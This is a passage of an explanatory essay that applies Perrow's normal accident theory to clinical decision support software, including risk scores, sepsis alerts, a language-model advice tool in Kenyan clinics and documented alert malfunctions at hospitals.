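# Clinical decision support as complex but loosely coupled automation

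## Perrow's chart and what clinical decision support is

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician warnings, risk scores, suggested diagnoses or suggested treatments for a particular patient. Such systems go back to the 1970s, according to the review *An overview of clinical decision support systems*. Many now run inside the electronic health record, so a doctor or nurse sees their output while treating the patient. The output is sometimes wrong. How much harm follows depends partly on the software and partly on who checks the output, how long they have, and what else they can do.

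In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow sorts systems by two properties, complexity and coupling. The book grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Complexity is the degree to which a system's parts can affect one another in unexpected ways. Coupling is how quickly and directly trouble in one part reaches the next. One view holds that clinical decision support is complex but loosely coupled, meaning that its parts may interact in surprising ways but people have the time and the means to stop an error before it hurts anyone. Testing that view on a particular tool requires using Perrow's terms in their exact sense.

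### Complexity and coupling

Perrow restates his theory in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*. He assumes that nothing people design, build and run is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and the environment can all fail, so people add safeguards such as alarms and spare parts. Occasionally two or more small failures interact in a way that no designer anticipated, which defeats the safeguards and confuses the operators.

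Interactive complexity is the degree to which the parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned, unexpected or invisible ways. In a complex system, the parts are close together, share connections and feed back on one another. Controls interact, and operators have only indirect information about what is happening inside. Perrow calls the opposite a linear system, in which the parts are spread apart, each control has a single purpose, and people understand the process well. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex, because a fault in one stage can disturb another some distance away. In a linear system such as an assembly line, a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

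Coupling concerns how a fault spreads. In a tightly coupled system, what happens in one part quickly and directly affects another, with little time, spare resource or alternative to stop it. In a loosely coupled system people can delay a step, change the order of steps or do the job another way, and so contain the fault. Perrow draws the contrast under six heads:

| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
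|---|---|---|
| Delay | Processing cannot wait | Processing can wait |
| Order of steps | Fixed | Changeable |
| Methods | Only one way to reach the goal | Alternative ways exist |
| Slack in supplies, equipment and staff | Little | Some is possible |
| Buffers and redundancies | Deliberate, designed in | Fortuitously available |
| Substitutes for supplies, equipment and staff | Limited, designed in | Fortuitously available |

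The last two rows describe where safeguards come from. A tightly coupled system may have many safeguards, but they are all planned, and there is little room to improvise if a failure gets past them. In a loosely coupled system, help can also come by luck. A buffer is anything that stands between an error and its harm. On a hospital ward, a rule that a second nurse must sign for a dangerous drug is a designed-in buffer, while a pharmacist who happens to remember the patient and queries the dose is a fortuitous one. Nobody wrote the pharmacist's memory into a procedure, and nobody would notice its loss if a new ordering system bypassed the pharmacy.

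Perrow plots complexity against coupling on a chart with four quadrants. A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled. A dam is linear and tightly coupled. Engineers can understand what has broken, but they cannot isolate it, and one failed component brings down others. Assembly-line production is linear and loosely coupled. Perrow's example of a complex and loosely coupled system is the university. People there interact in ways that nobody planned, and Perrow observes that universities value this. Yet a university can find a substitute for an absent teacher or dean, and it can delay or reverse a mistaken decision. Students can take courses in various orders and master the material by different paths. Calling decision support complex but loosely coupled puts it in the same quadrant as the university. The placement of hospitals themselves is a separate question and is open to dispute.

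Systems can move on the chart. Perrow's example is air traffic control, which became somewhat less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were technically feasible. A shift along one axis may also cause a shift along the other. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a critique of Perrow's theory on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology site, argues that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity, because a tightly coupled part has strong links to many others. On that reasoning, if a hospital connects a risk score directly to its paging system, bed management and standing orders, the score's errors will take effect faster and be harder to foresee.

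Perrow distinguishes two kinds of accident. One is the system accident, in which several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated. He also calls it a normal accident because the possibility of it is built into the system, although such accidents are rare. His model case is Three Mile Island, where four things failed. Three of these failures had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have dealt with any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading instrument readings. The operators responded as trained, which made the situation worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

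A component failure accident follows from the failure of one part, or of parts linked in an expected sequence. Psych Safety's summary of *Normal Accidents* distinguishes it from a system accident by whether the designers had anticipated the interaction between the failures. Component failure accidents are far more common, and some are enormous. Perrow does not count the gas leak at Bhopal or the Chernobyl explosion as true system accidents, because designers, managers and workers made large and avoidable mistakes. A medical risk score that ranks patients badly is a failed component, and if its ranking directly determines treatment, patients can be harmed without any unexpected interaction. Loose coupling protects against these ordinary failures as well as against unexpected interactions.

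Some complex, tightly coupled systems could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas. Perrow recommends abandoning these systems, scaling them back sharply, or completely redesigning them to be more linear and more loosely coupled. He doubts that trying harder is enough, because even a careful operator of such a system will eventually meet a combination of failures that nobody foresaw.

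### Four kinds of decision support

People use the term "clinical decision support" loosely. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, notes in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that the label can cover reminders, clinical guidelines, documentation templates and reference material. The software that matters for Perrow's question produces output specific to an individual patient. Its four main kinds differ in how much of the reasoning behind the output a clinician can see.

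Rule-based alerts are the simplest kind of clinical decision support. Programmers and clinicians write rules in advance, and the software compares the patient's record with them. For example, when a doctor enters a prescription, the software checks it against the patient's other drugs and warns of any dangerous interaction. The doctor then decides whether to change the prescription. In 2019 and 2020, Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, added rule-based decision trees to its electronic record to remind clinicians of the recommended steps for some common conditions. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that within a year, adherence to guidelines at Penda had risen from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time, so the rise cannot be credited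 to the rules alone, and the rules covered only a narrow range of the cases clinicians saw. One advantage of rules is that people can read them. *Interval Coded Scoring* recounts that many early "expert systems", including MYCIN, which selected antibiotics, could list the rules behind a conclusion on request.

Risk scores turn several facts about a patient into one number. Older ones can be worked out by hand. CURB-65, for pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, raised blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more, and the total corresponds to a risk and to possible treatment. For newer scores, a machine-learning program uses past patients' records to work out how much weight to give each of many variables. *Developing a framework for evidence-based grading and assessment of predictive tools* treats the two as ends of one range, since both use clinical variables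 to derive the likelihood of a disease or an outcome. Hospitals often choose a threshold above which the score triggers an alert, and a nurse or doctor then examines the patient. One such score is the Epic sepsis model, which scores hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

Image diagnosis software analyzes a scan or a photograph. It may mark a suspicious area for a radiologist to look at, or it may classify the image as showing a disease or not. A specialist usually makes the final reading, but FDA treats all such software as a medical device even then. In autonomous diagnosis, people act on the software's result without any clinician interpreting the image. IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes, works this way, so it barely fits the term "support".

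Language-model advice is the newest kind of decision support. A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses one during consultations. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important field of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the system sends the model the notes so far, with a summary of relevant guidelines and some worked examples. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green means no concern. Yellow displays a bell, which the clinician may ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. The clinician makes every decision about treatment. Korom and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI or Penda, studied a version that used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

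### What the accuracy figures measure

Developers and hospitals describe these tools with a few standard figures. In an invented example, a tool checks 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| No alert | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag, here 720 of 900, also 80%. A clinician looking at an alert needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct, here 80 of 260, or about 31%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have the disease, here 720 of 740, or about 97%.

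The predictive values change with how common the disease is, even if the tool stays the same. On a ward where only 20 patients in 1,000 have the disease, this tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would flag 16 of the 20 and also 196 of the other 980. The positive predictive value would fall to 16 in 212, under 8%. Staff would have to check the tool under much worse conditions, following up about 12 false alarms for each real case.

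Sensitivity and specificity depend on where the hospital sets the alert threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises a score's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate (one minus specificity) as the threshold moves. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. If two ill patients score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the ill patient has the higher score in three of the four possible pairings of an ill patient with a healthy one, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

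AUC does not measure when an alert arrives or whether anybody acts on it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) classes such figures as properties of a component. It argues that they are necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish that the whole system is safe, since accidents can happen when no component has failed.

A tool can give good advice without measurably improving patients' outcomes, as a trial of AI Consult shows. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the tool with 103 clinicians at 16 Kenyan clinics. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with a red alert and rated 918 of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of patients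 whose clinicians did not, a difference that was not significant after statistical adjustment. Failures were rare in both groups, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

### The argument for loose coupling

The view that decision support is loosely coupled can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. A clinician reviews the software's output before it affects the patient.
2. Enough time passes between an error and irreversible harm for someone to notice the error and correct it.
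3. Other paths to the right diagnosis or treatment remain open if the software is wrong or unavailable.

If all three hold, people can contain the software's errors, and the tool is loosely coupled.

The three premises correspond to rows of Perrow's table. Clinician review is a buffer, time for correction means that processing can wait, and other paths are alternative methods and substitutes. No premise covers slack in staff, but the first depends on it, because a clinician with forty patients does not review an alert in the same way as one with four. The premises also depend on each other. Review comes too late if the clinician spots the error after the surgeon has operated, and a spare week is no help if nobody has a reason to look again. The argument does not address complexity, so a tool could satisfy all three premises and still go wrong in ways that no one predicted.

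Each premise is a factual claim about a particular tool in a particular place, and each can be false. This is easy to overlook because people define decision support partly by the clinician's review. *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a review of diagnostic error, says the goal of such systems is to aid clinicians, not replace them. US law builds on the same idea. To escape regulation as a medical device, software must meet four criteria, one of which is that its maker intends it to let health professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it. Because this criterion concerns only the maker's intent, observation is needed to find out whether busy clinicians do review the basis.

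In the AI Consult trial, clinicians followed the advice in the 1,000 red alerts fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. Even if those included all 195 full acceptances, at least 521 of the 805 departures from the advice lacked a good clinical reason, in the panel's judgement. So a red window that demands acknowledgement does not guarantee sound review. But this evidence bears only indirectly on the first premise, because most of the advice was good and the clinicians' most common fault was to leave some or all of it undone. Loose coupling requires them to catch bad advice, and only 42 of the 1,000 pieces fell on the unsafe side of the panel's scale.

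Time pressure can also prevent review. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington writes that, under FDA's 2026 position, software for time-critical decisions might not allow a professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently. FDA has not said which decisions count as time-critical. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, FDA will also consider how automated the software is.

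Even in an ordinary consultation, there can be little time for advice to be useful. Penda first ran AI Consult when a patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable about taking it back. A calculation based on the disease alone would have missed this social obstacle, because nothing irreversible had happened to the patient on the way to the pharmacy. Penda moved the check earlier and chose a quick model over slower ones that reason at greater length, so that advice would arrive before the clinician had settled on a plan.

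In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) apply Perrow's ideas to AI components in general. They say timely human intervention depends on four things: the delay before an output takes effect, how visible the system's state is, how much attention the operators pay, and whether they can correct a problem they find. The last of these bears on the third premise. Correction is easy if people can switch the AI off without disrupting the work, or if a backup can take over quickly, and hard if there is no alternative. The clinicians in the trial's control group used the same electronic record without the language model, so those clinics had another way of working. But a clinic that buys image-reading software because nobody there can read the images must send the patient elsewhere if it suspects a wrong result. The third premise then depends on whether a specialist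 is within reach and how long the wait is.

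## Choosing what to place on the chart: a tool, a procedure or a hospital

The three premises concern one tool in one place. Writers who apply Perrow's theory to medicine usually place something larger on the chart, such as the hospital or health care as a whole, and they disagree about where it belongs. Much of the disagreement arises because they are placing different things.

### Where writers have placed hospitals

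Perrow's own position on hospitals is unsettled. The chart printed with *Accidents, Normal* includes universities, welfare agencies, the post office and trade schools, but not hospitals. Yet he opens the article by listing hospitals and medical equipment among the complex, tightly coupled systems to which his theory applies. Later he is more tentative, mentioning hospital procedures and medical equipment as possible additions to the list of risky systems, which people are only now starting to recognise.

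*To Err is Human* (2000), the Institute of Medicine's influential American report on medical error, notes that Perrow did not classify health care, but agrees with others who have called it complex and tightly coupled. Based on the examples of the emergency room, the surgical suite and the intensive care unit, it concludes that health care may count as an industry prone to accidents. This generalizes a lot from three examples, since these are the places where patients are sickest and staff have the least time. The report acknowledges in an endnote that health care may be loosely coupled in places. For example, an emergency patient may pass from the ambulance to the emergency room, then to an outpatient clinic and home care, and these services are only loosely connected.

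The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality applies Perrow's categories to whole organisations. In its summary of *Normal Accidents*, it writes that many health care organisations would meet his definition of complexity, but only hospitals would count as tightly coupled. The agency's test for tight coupling is whether a process, once started, must finish within a certain time. A heart operation meets that test, but plenty of other hospital work, such as a routine follow-up appointment, does not.

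Tamuz and Harrison (2006), in *Improving Patient Safety in Hospitals*, apply Perrow's theory to common safety practices and reach the opposite conclusion, that hospitals tend to be loosely coupled. This is plausible if the hospital is viewed as an organisation. A mistake on one ward seldom stops work on another, the eye clinic can run late without disturbing the maternity unit, and staff can often postpone a test or send a patient elsewhere.

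These writers can all be right about the system each had in mind. An operation and the hospital around it are both systems, and the Institute of Medicine points out that any one element probably belongs to several. An operating room is part of a surgical department, which is part of a hospital, which may be part of a larger network.

A case in the same report shows how much the choice matters. A nurse who had joined the hospital a few weeks earlier set up three drug pumps for a heart procedure, one of them a slightly unfamiliar model. The anaesthesiologist usually checked the pumps, but he arrived late from another operation and only glanced at them. Halfway through, the patient's blood pressure rose, so he started another pump. He saw no drug dripping, found a closed clamp on the tube and opened it. Then an alarm drew him to a different pump, which also had a closed clamp. By the time he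 returned to the pump he had started, its drug had been running freely and the patient had received an overdose. The team responded, and the patient recovered.

The report classifies this drug-delivery system as both complex and tightly coupled. Three devices were running close together and two had trouble at once, which made the situation hard to understand. Each step also depended on earlier ones, from assembling the pumps to calculating the doses, and the drug reached the patient before anyone noticed the fault. But the hospital's review committee discussed the case two weeks later, and it had time to call in the engineers who had tested the pump and hear two conflicting explanations. A single mark on the chart could not describe both processes, even though they took place in the same hospital and concerned the same patient.

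### What tightens the coupling

In Tamuz and Harrison's account, a hospital's position on the chart can change because its coupling becomes tighter under four conditions: emergencies, technology-based procedures, chemical processes and automation. Ordinary hospital work includes examples of each.

In an emergency, the patient's condition determines how quickly staff must act. A surgeon can postpone a hernia repair when the operating list is full, but not surgery on a patient who is bleeding heavily. The hospital also has less slack, because the emergency takes staff away from other patients.

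Technology-based procedures tighten coupling by fixing the order of steps and making the patient depend on equipment. During open-heart surgery, for example, a heart-lung machine does the work of the patient's heart and lungs. The team must connect it before stopping the heart, and if it fails, they have very little time to restore circulation.

Chemical processes matter because a drug continues to act after the clinician has changed their mind. A nurse can stop an infusion but cannot take back the dose already in the blood. Some drugs have an antidote and others wear off within minutes, so two errors that look identical on a prescription chart can leave very different amounts of time to correct them.

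Automation carries an instruction from one step to the next with no person in between. This condition is the most directly relevant to decision support. Tamuz and Harrison examine it through computerised order entry, in which doctors type prescriptions and test requests into a computer instead of writing them on paper. They argue that order entry makes the process less complex but more tightly coupled.

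Both effects come from removing handovers. A doctor writes a paper order, a clerk may copy it, someone takes it to the pharmacy, and a pharmacist deciphers it. People can misread or lose the order at each step. A computer removes several of these steps, so there are fewer chances to misread or lose the order. But each handover also took time and showed the order to another person, who might have questioned it. With fewer handovers, if a doctor types 100 milligrams instead of 10, the pharmacy immediately receives a legible order for the wrong dose. Tamuz and Harrison are concerned with errors like this, which are infrequent but can spread quickly and do serious harm.

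Order entry may also bring new faults, but the argument about coupling would hold even if the system carried every order perfectly. The Institute of Medicine makes the related point that technology can allow fewer people to do a task that several people used to watch over, which may affect how well they discover errors and recover from them.

A hospital can restore some of the lost delay by requiring a pharmacist to approve certain drugs before the dispensing cabinet releases them, or by making the computer reject a dose above a set limit. In Perrow's terms, these safeguards replace fortuitous buffers with designed-in ones, which catch only the errors their designers thought of.

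### Placing the task

It therefore makes sense to place the task that the tool serves on the chart. A whole hospital is too large a unit because it contains both tightly and loosely coupled processes, and the software is too small because it does not alone determine how long staff have or what else they can do. A hospital might print a risk score on a list for the morning round, or it might let the same score start a treatment order automatically. The code would be identical, but staff would have hours to catch an error in the first case and perhaps no time in the second.

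For this purpose, a task starts when the software receives its data and ends when the patient either has been irreversibly harmed or is no longer in danger from an error. A description of the task should include who receives the output, what that person normally does next, and what harm a wrong output could cause. It helps to treat false alarms and missed cases separately, because a false alarm prompts someone to look at the patient and a miss does not.

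The description should cover periods of strain as well as typical ones. Wong and Pawlicki (2025), in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, observe that treating a patient in the same radiotherapy clinic carries a different risk when the clinic is overly busy. A hospital with no free beds or spare staff has lost much of its slack, so a placement based on a quiet day would overstate how much it has.

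Four tools illustrate the method. The first is a score that estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, to help a doctor and patient decide whether to use a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The second is an alert that a patient on an ordinary ward may be developing sepsis. The third checks brain scans for a blocked artery and messages a stroke specialist. The fourth, an anaesthesia controller, uses sensors to estimate how deeply a patient is unconscious and adjusts the flow of anaesthetic itself. The controller acts instead of advising, so it falls outside the definition of decision support, but it is a useful comparison.

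The answers below assume typical arrangements, and a particular hospital's answers could differ.

| Perrow's question | Statin risk score | Ward sepsis alert | Stroke-imaging alert | Anaesthesia controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the next step wait? | Yes, usually for weeks | For an hour or a few hours, depending on how ill the patient is | Hardly; minutes matter | No; the drug is already flowing |
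| Can the order of steps change? | Yes; the doctor can repeat a blood test or talk to the patient first | Partly; staff can examine, test and treat in different orders | Little; the scan has to come before the treatment | No; the device measures and adjusts in a continuous loop |
| Is there another method? | Yes; a different score or the doctor's judgement | Yes; routine observations and a bedside examination | Yes, if a radiologist promptly reads every scan anyway | Yes; the anaesthetist can set the dose by hand |
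| Is there slack in staff? | Usually | Some by day, less at night | Little; few specialists are on call | Little, but an anaesthetist is already in the room |
| Where do the buffers come from? | Largely chance: a later appointment, a pharmacist, the patient's own doubts | Both: planned nursing rounds, and a relative who notices a change | Mostly design: the routine reading and the specialist's own look at the scan | Design: dose limits, alarms and continuous monitoring |
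| Are there substitutes? | Yes; almost any doctor can redo the assessment | Usually; another nurse or doctor can examine the patient | Only by arrangement, such as a specialist at another hospital | Only those prepared in advance, such as a manually controlled pump |

The statin score is loosely coupled on every row. Suppose a clerk records a smoker as a non-smoker, so the score comes out too low and the patient goes without the drug. The doctor can correct this at the next visit with little harm done, because the benefit of a statin builds up over years. Loose coupling makes this correction possible, but nothing prompts anyone to look again. If nobody updates the record, the mistake may last for a decade, and the patient will have no symptoms to reveal it.

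The sepsis alert falls in the middle, and its two types of error have different consequences. After a false alarm, a nurse examines a patient who doesn't have sepsis, which takes some time and perhaps leads to an unnecessary dose of antibiotics. After a miss, the patient depends on the ward's ordinary observations. These are a real alternative method as long as staff make them as often and as attentively as they did before the hospital installed the alert. If nurses start to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, the alternative weakens even though the written procedure has not changed.

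The stroke alert shows why a tool and its use need to be considered separately. Treatment for a blocked artery in the brain is extremely urgent, so the task is tightly coupled in time whether or not the hospital has any software. If the alert only adds a message to the specialist while a radiologist reads the scan as usual, a patient whose stroke it misses is treated as quickly as they would have been without it. A false alarm takes a few minutes of the specialist's time. But the hospital might instead use the software to sort the queue, so that radiologists read flagged scans first. A patient whose stroke the software missed would then wait longer than they would have without it, so the error itself would delay urgent treatment.

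No clinician reviews each of the anaesthesia controller's adjustments before it takes effect, so the first premise of the argument for loose coupling fails. The second holds only weakly, because if a sensor slips and falsely indicates that the patient is waking, the controller will give more anaesthetic, and the patient's blood pressure may fall within minutes. The third holds better, because the anaesthetist is present and can take over by hand, whereas a stroke patient in a small hospital at night may have nobody nearby who can do the specialist's job. The controller is the most tightly coupled of the four on delay and order, but not on every row.

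Averaging the six answers would be a mistake, because tight coupling on one can be enough to harm a patient even if the other five are loose.

### Whether the chart measures anything

Critics of the theory complain, more basically, that Perrow never defined his two axes well enough for anyone to place a system on them reliably. Hopkins (1999), in *The limits of normal accident theory*, says the theory's concepts are ill-defined, which leaves serious doubt about what the theory covers. He adds that it applies to only a very small category of accidents and has very limited relevance to policy. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, cites Hopkins's objection that there are no criteria for measuring complexity and coupling.

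Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) object in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow puts whole industries at single points on the chart, although designs within an industry vary. For instance, he classes space missions as complex and tightly coupled, but they say spacecraft designers use conservative, loosely coupled designs. They add that the placements predict accidents poorly. Commercial aircraft are in the most dangerous quadrant but have a remarkably low accident rate, while mining is low on the chart and has a long history of accidents.

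One problem is that the chart leaves out the hazard, the event that people want to avoid. A teddy bear factory and a refinery might have equally complicated production lines, but only the refinery can explode. Leveson and colleagues therefore insist that anyone comparing likelihoods has to specify the event. The same applies to the four medical tasks. The statin score and the anaesthesia controller can cause different harms, so their positions on the chart alone do not show which is more dangerous.

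In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow admits that he may have judged some systems' complexity and coupling from a rough idea of how often they had accidents. If so, the chart cannot explain the accidents, because they helped determine where he placed the systems. The same circularity could affect the debate about hospitals. Someone who starts from the high toll of medical error will look for signs of tight coupling and find them in an intensive care unit. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* examines a related problem, whether any evidence could disprove the theory. One difficulty it identifies is that a system that has never had a normal accident could still have one.

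Some researchers have tried to measure complexity rather than judge it. Sammarco describes a study of oil refineries by Wolf (2000), who based an index of complexity on the number of process units and the pipes and junctions connecting them. Refineries that were highly complex and tightly coupled had more accidental releases, fires and explosions. This is better evidence for Perrow's idea than a comparison of refineries with universities would be, because the refineries belonged to one industry and faced similar hazards. However, an index based on process units and pipes cannot be applied to a hospital ward.

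Sammarco's own experiment concerned software. He had 32 people operate simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting control system, then asked them how predictable, observable and usable it was. They rated the more complex versions lower. Five of his 15 measures of the system's structure were associated with the ratings. The measures covered features such as how many paths ran through the system and how many parts depended on a shared one. They measure complexity, so the experiment provides no scale for coupling, the axis in dispute for decision support.

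The criticism is sound if the aim is to calculate a risk. The chart can't show how many patients a sepsis alert will harm or which of two similar products is safer. But Perrow's questions may still be useful, and Leveson and colleagues themselves consider his identification of complexity and coupling a substantial contribution. They propose classifying systems by their design features instead of their industry, which is similar to placing the task on the chart instead of the hospital.

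Some of the same critics also treat the axes as advice to designers. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) say that Perrow provides a clue to building safer systems, which is to reduce complexity and tight coupling where possible. In air traffic control, their example, designers imposed the separation between aircraft that Perrow mentions, but also divided the airspace into sectors and restricted how controllers hand aircraft from one sector to another. Loosening the coupling in this way can reduce efficiency or rule out extra functions, so designers often accept tight coupling. For example, a hospital that makes a pharmacist approve every high-risk order adds a check but processes those orders more slowly.

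Used in this way, the coupling questions also become easier to test. Experts may never agree on whether a stroke service is "tightly coupled", but they can check the hospital's records to see how long radiologists take to read an unflagged scan at three in the morning. They can also use the records to check a vendor's claim that a specialist looks at every case before treatment. The chart gives no rule for combining these findings into a verdict, so people still have to judge which matters most for the harm in question.

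### One patient at a time

Perrow remarked, in a passage that Sammarco quotes, that his idea had "seeped into many areas where I never thought to apply it". Applying it to medicine also means applying it to accidents that are mostly far smaller than the catastrophes that concerned him. His article puts the death toll of the Bhopal gas leak at between 4,000 and 10,000, whereas medical accidents usually harm one patient at a time.

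Small accidents can still add up. Suppose hospitals use a prescribing tool for five million orders a year, and its errors seriously harm one patient for every 20,000 orders, or 250 patients a year. Across 200 hospitals, that is little more than one case each on average, and staff may well blame it on bad luck or an individual's mistake. The tool would harm as many people as a major industrial disaster, though no single event would have more than one victim. The total is the same whether the errors are unrelated or all come from one faulty rule, although a faulty rule would be easier to fix once someone had found it.

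How harm is distributed affects who notices it. The Institute of Medicine contrasts aviation, where pilots are exposed to their own accidents, with medicine, where the harm falls on the patient and only rarely on the professional or the organisation. Accidents to single patients also attract less attention than a plane crash. This may partly explain why improvement has been slow. According to *Safety III*, efforts since *To Err is Human* have made relatively limited progress against preventable harm, except in a few targeted areas.

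Perrow's harshest recommendation, to abandon some systems, rests on their potential for catastrophe as well as their place on the chart, so tight coupling alone does not justify abandoning a medical device. An anaesthesia controller can injure only the patient connected to it, and it should be judged by whether it injures more patients than anaesthetists do when they set the dose by hand. A loosely coupled system can still harm many people. A statin score that slightly underestimates risk in millions of people could lead to more heart attacks than the controller causes injuries, even though doctors had years to correct the error for each patient.

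## Judging complexity: how decision support goes wrong in unexpected ways

Complexity, the other axis of Perrow's chart, must be judged separately from coupling. It is easy to confuse with inaccuracy, but a tool can have either without the other. A tool is complex if it can interact with the things around it in unplanned or hidden ways, and inaccurate if it often gives the wrong answer to the question it was built for.

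### Telling complexity from inaccuracy

Some drugs can disturb the heartbeat of patients with a long QT interval, which is measured from a heart tracing. *Impact of an Alert-Based Inpatient Clinical Decision Support Tool* describes a simple rule for preventing this. If a doctor orders one of these drugs for a patient with an earlier QT reading of 500 milliseconds or more, an alert opens that the doctor must respond to before continuing. The rule can easily be wrong, because the earlier reading may be out of date and the formula that adjusts it for heart rate gives too high a figure when the heart is beating fast. But anyone who reads the rule can predict these errors, so they are problems of accuracy rather than complexity.

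A similar alert failed in a way its builders had not foreseen. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) reports that it warned about patients who were using antibiotic eye drops. The antibiotics can affect the heart when swallowed or injected, but eye drops do not carry the same risk. The medical reasoning behind the alert was sound, but it malfunctioned because a list of drugs did not distinguish eye drops from tablets.

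A tool can also cause trouble while doing exactly what its designers intended. *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a rule in the US Department of Veterans Affairs health system that copies a patient's latest measured weight into the field used for drug doses. Staff on hospital wards value the rule because doctors there often forget to enter a dosing weight. Cancer specialists, however, want the weight to stay fixed throughout a course of chemotherapy. When a primary care clinic weighs one of their patients, the rule changes the dosing weight, the chemotherapy plan becomes inaccurate, and staff have to review it by hand.

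Kroll and colleagues argue that a good score for a component does not establish that the system is safe. Engineers test a component against its specification under assumed conditions, which leaves out what happens when it exchanges information with other software and with people. Kroll and colleagues also say that organisations often estimate risk by multiplying the probabilities that each component will fail. If two safeguards each fail once in a thousand cases, the estimated chance that both fail together is one in a million. That estimate is far too low if both safeguards read the patient's weight from the same field, because one wrong weight can defeat both. This does not show that any particular tool is dangerous, and a tool with a good score and few connections may be quite safe.

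After an error, a hospital can look for the source by rerunning the tool on the same patient with correct and complete data. If the new output is still wrong, the tool is inaccurate. If only the new output is right, the fault lies in how the data reached the tool. If both outputs are right, the fault lies in what people or other software did with the original. Before buying a tool, a hospital can list every system that supplies its data or uses its output, and ask who would be told if one of them changed.

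### The chain from data entry to action

Most decision support depends on a chain of steps. A clinician enters data, interfaces carry it between computer systems, and code lists sort it into categories such as "blood thinners". A rule or model then produces an output, a screen displays it, and someone places an order or takes other action. Different people usually maintain different steps, and each person may know little about the other steps.

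Thomas and colleagues describe ways these steps can go wrong at the VA. A doctor might type a drug's name as ordinary text, believing that the software can search it. The rules use only formal entries, so no warning about that drug appears. An outside clinic might use a different code for a treatment, so that a person can see the drug in the record but the rule does not detect it. If the servers are overloaded, the software may skip checks without any notice. A warning about a dangerous combination may look the same on the screen as a trivial one. In each case, the person at the next step has no sign that anything is missing.

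An overdose of the antibiotic Septra shows how several steps can combine to cause an error. Isegoria, a blog, quotes an account in which a doctor typed "160", meaning 160 milligrams, or one tablet. The ordering screen was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the software multiplied 160 by the patient's weight and the order became 38½ tablets. Rough Type, another blog, discusses what appears to be the same case. A pharmacy robot packed the tablets and sealed them in a bar-coded package, which made the dose look official, and a nurse who had doubts gave the child all of them. Both accounts are second-hand, but they illustrate how automation can remove a check. The robot packed what the order specified, while a person counting out 38 tablets for one dose might have questioned it.

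### Alerts that disappeared and alerts that multiplied

The most detailed account of decision support faults comes from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, which had built its own electronic record. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four of these faults in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*.

One reminder prompted doctors to check the thyroid once a year in patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. In November 2009, someone changed the medical record system's internal code for amiodarone from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the reminder. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code and still triggered it. New patients had the new code and did not trigger it, but the reminder applied only after a year of treatment, so nothing observable changed for the first year. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly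 as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new one took their place.

Another reminder prompted doctors to test two-year-olds for lead, as Massachusetts law requires. Someone added two conditions to the rule, apparently by mistake, one about the child's sex and one about smoking. Neither specified a value to match, so the rule could never be satisfied and the reminder stopped. Staff had not recorded any change to this rule in the manual change log since 2006, and the automatic log was faulty, so the investigators had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened. The reminders for children aged one, three and four kept working, so a doctor might still have tested a child a year late.

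A third fault followed a software upgrade. Programmers had tidied some code to make it easier to maintain. The change was not supposed to affect reminders, but they began appearing for the wrong patients, often several times. A healthy two-month-old boy's record showed reminders for mammograms, cervical smears and cholesterol tests.

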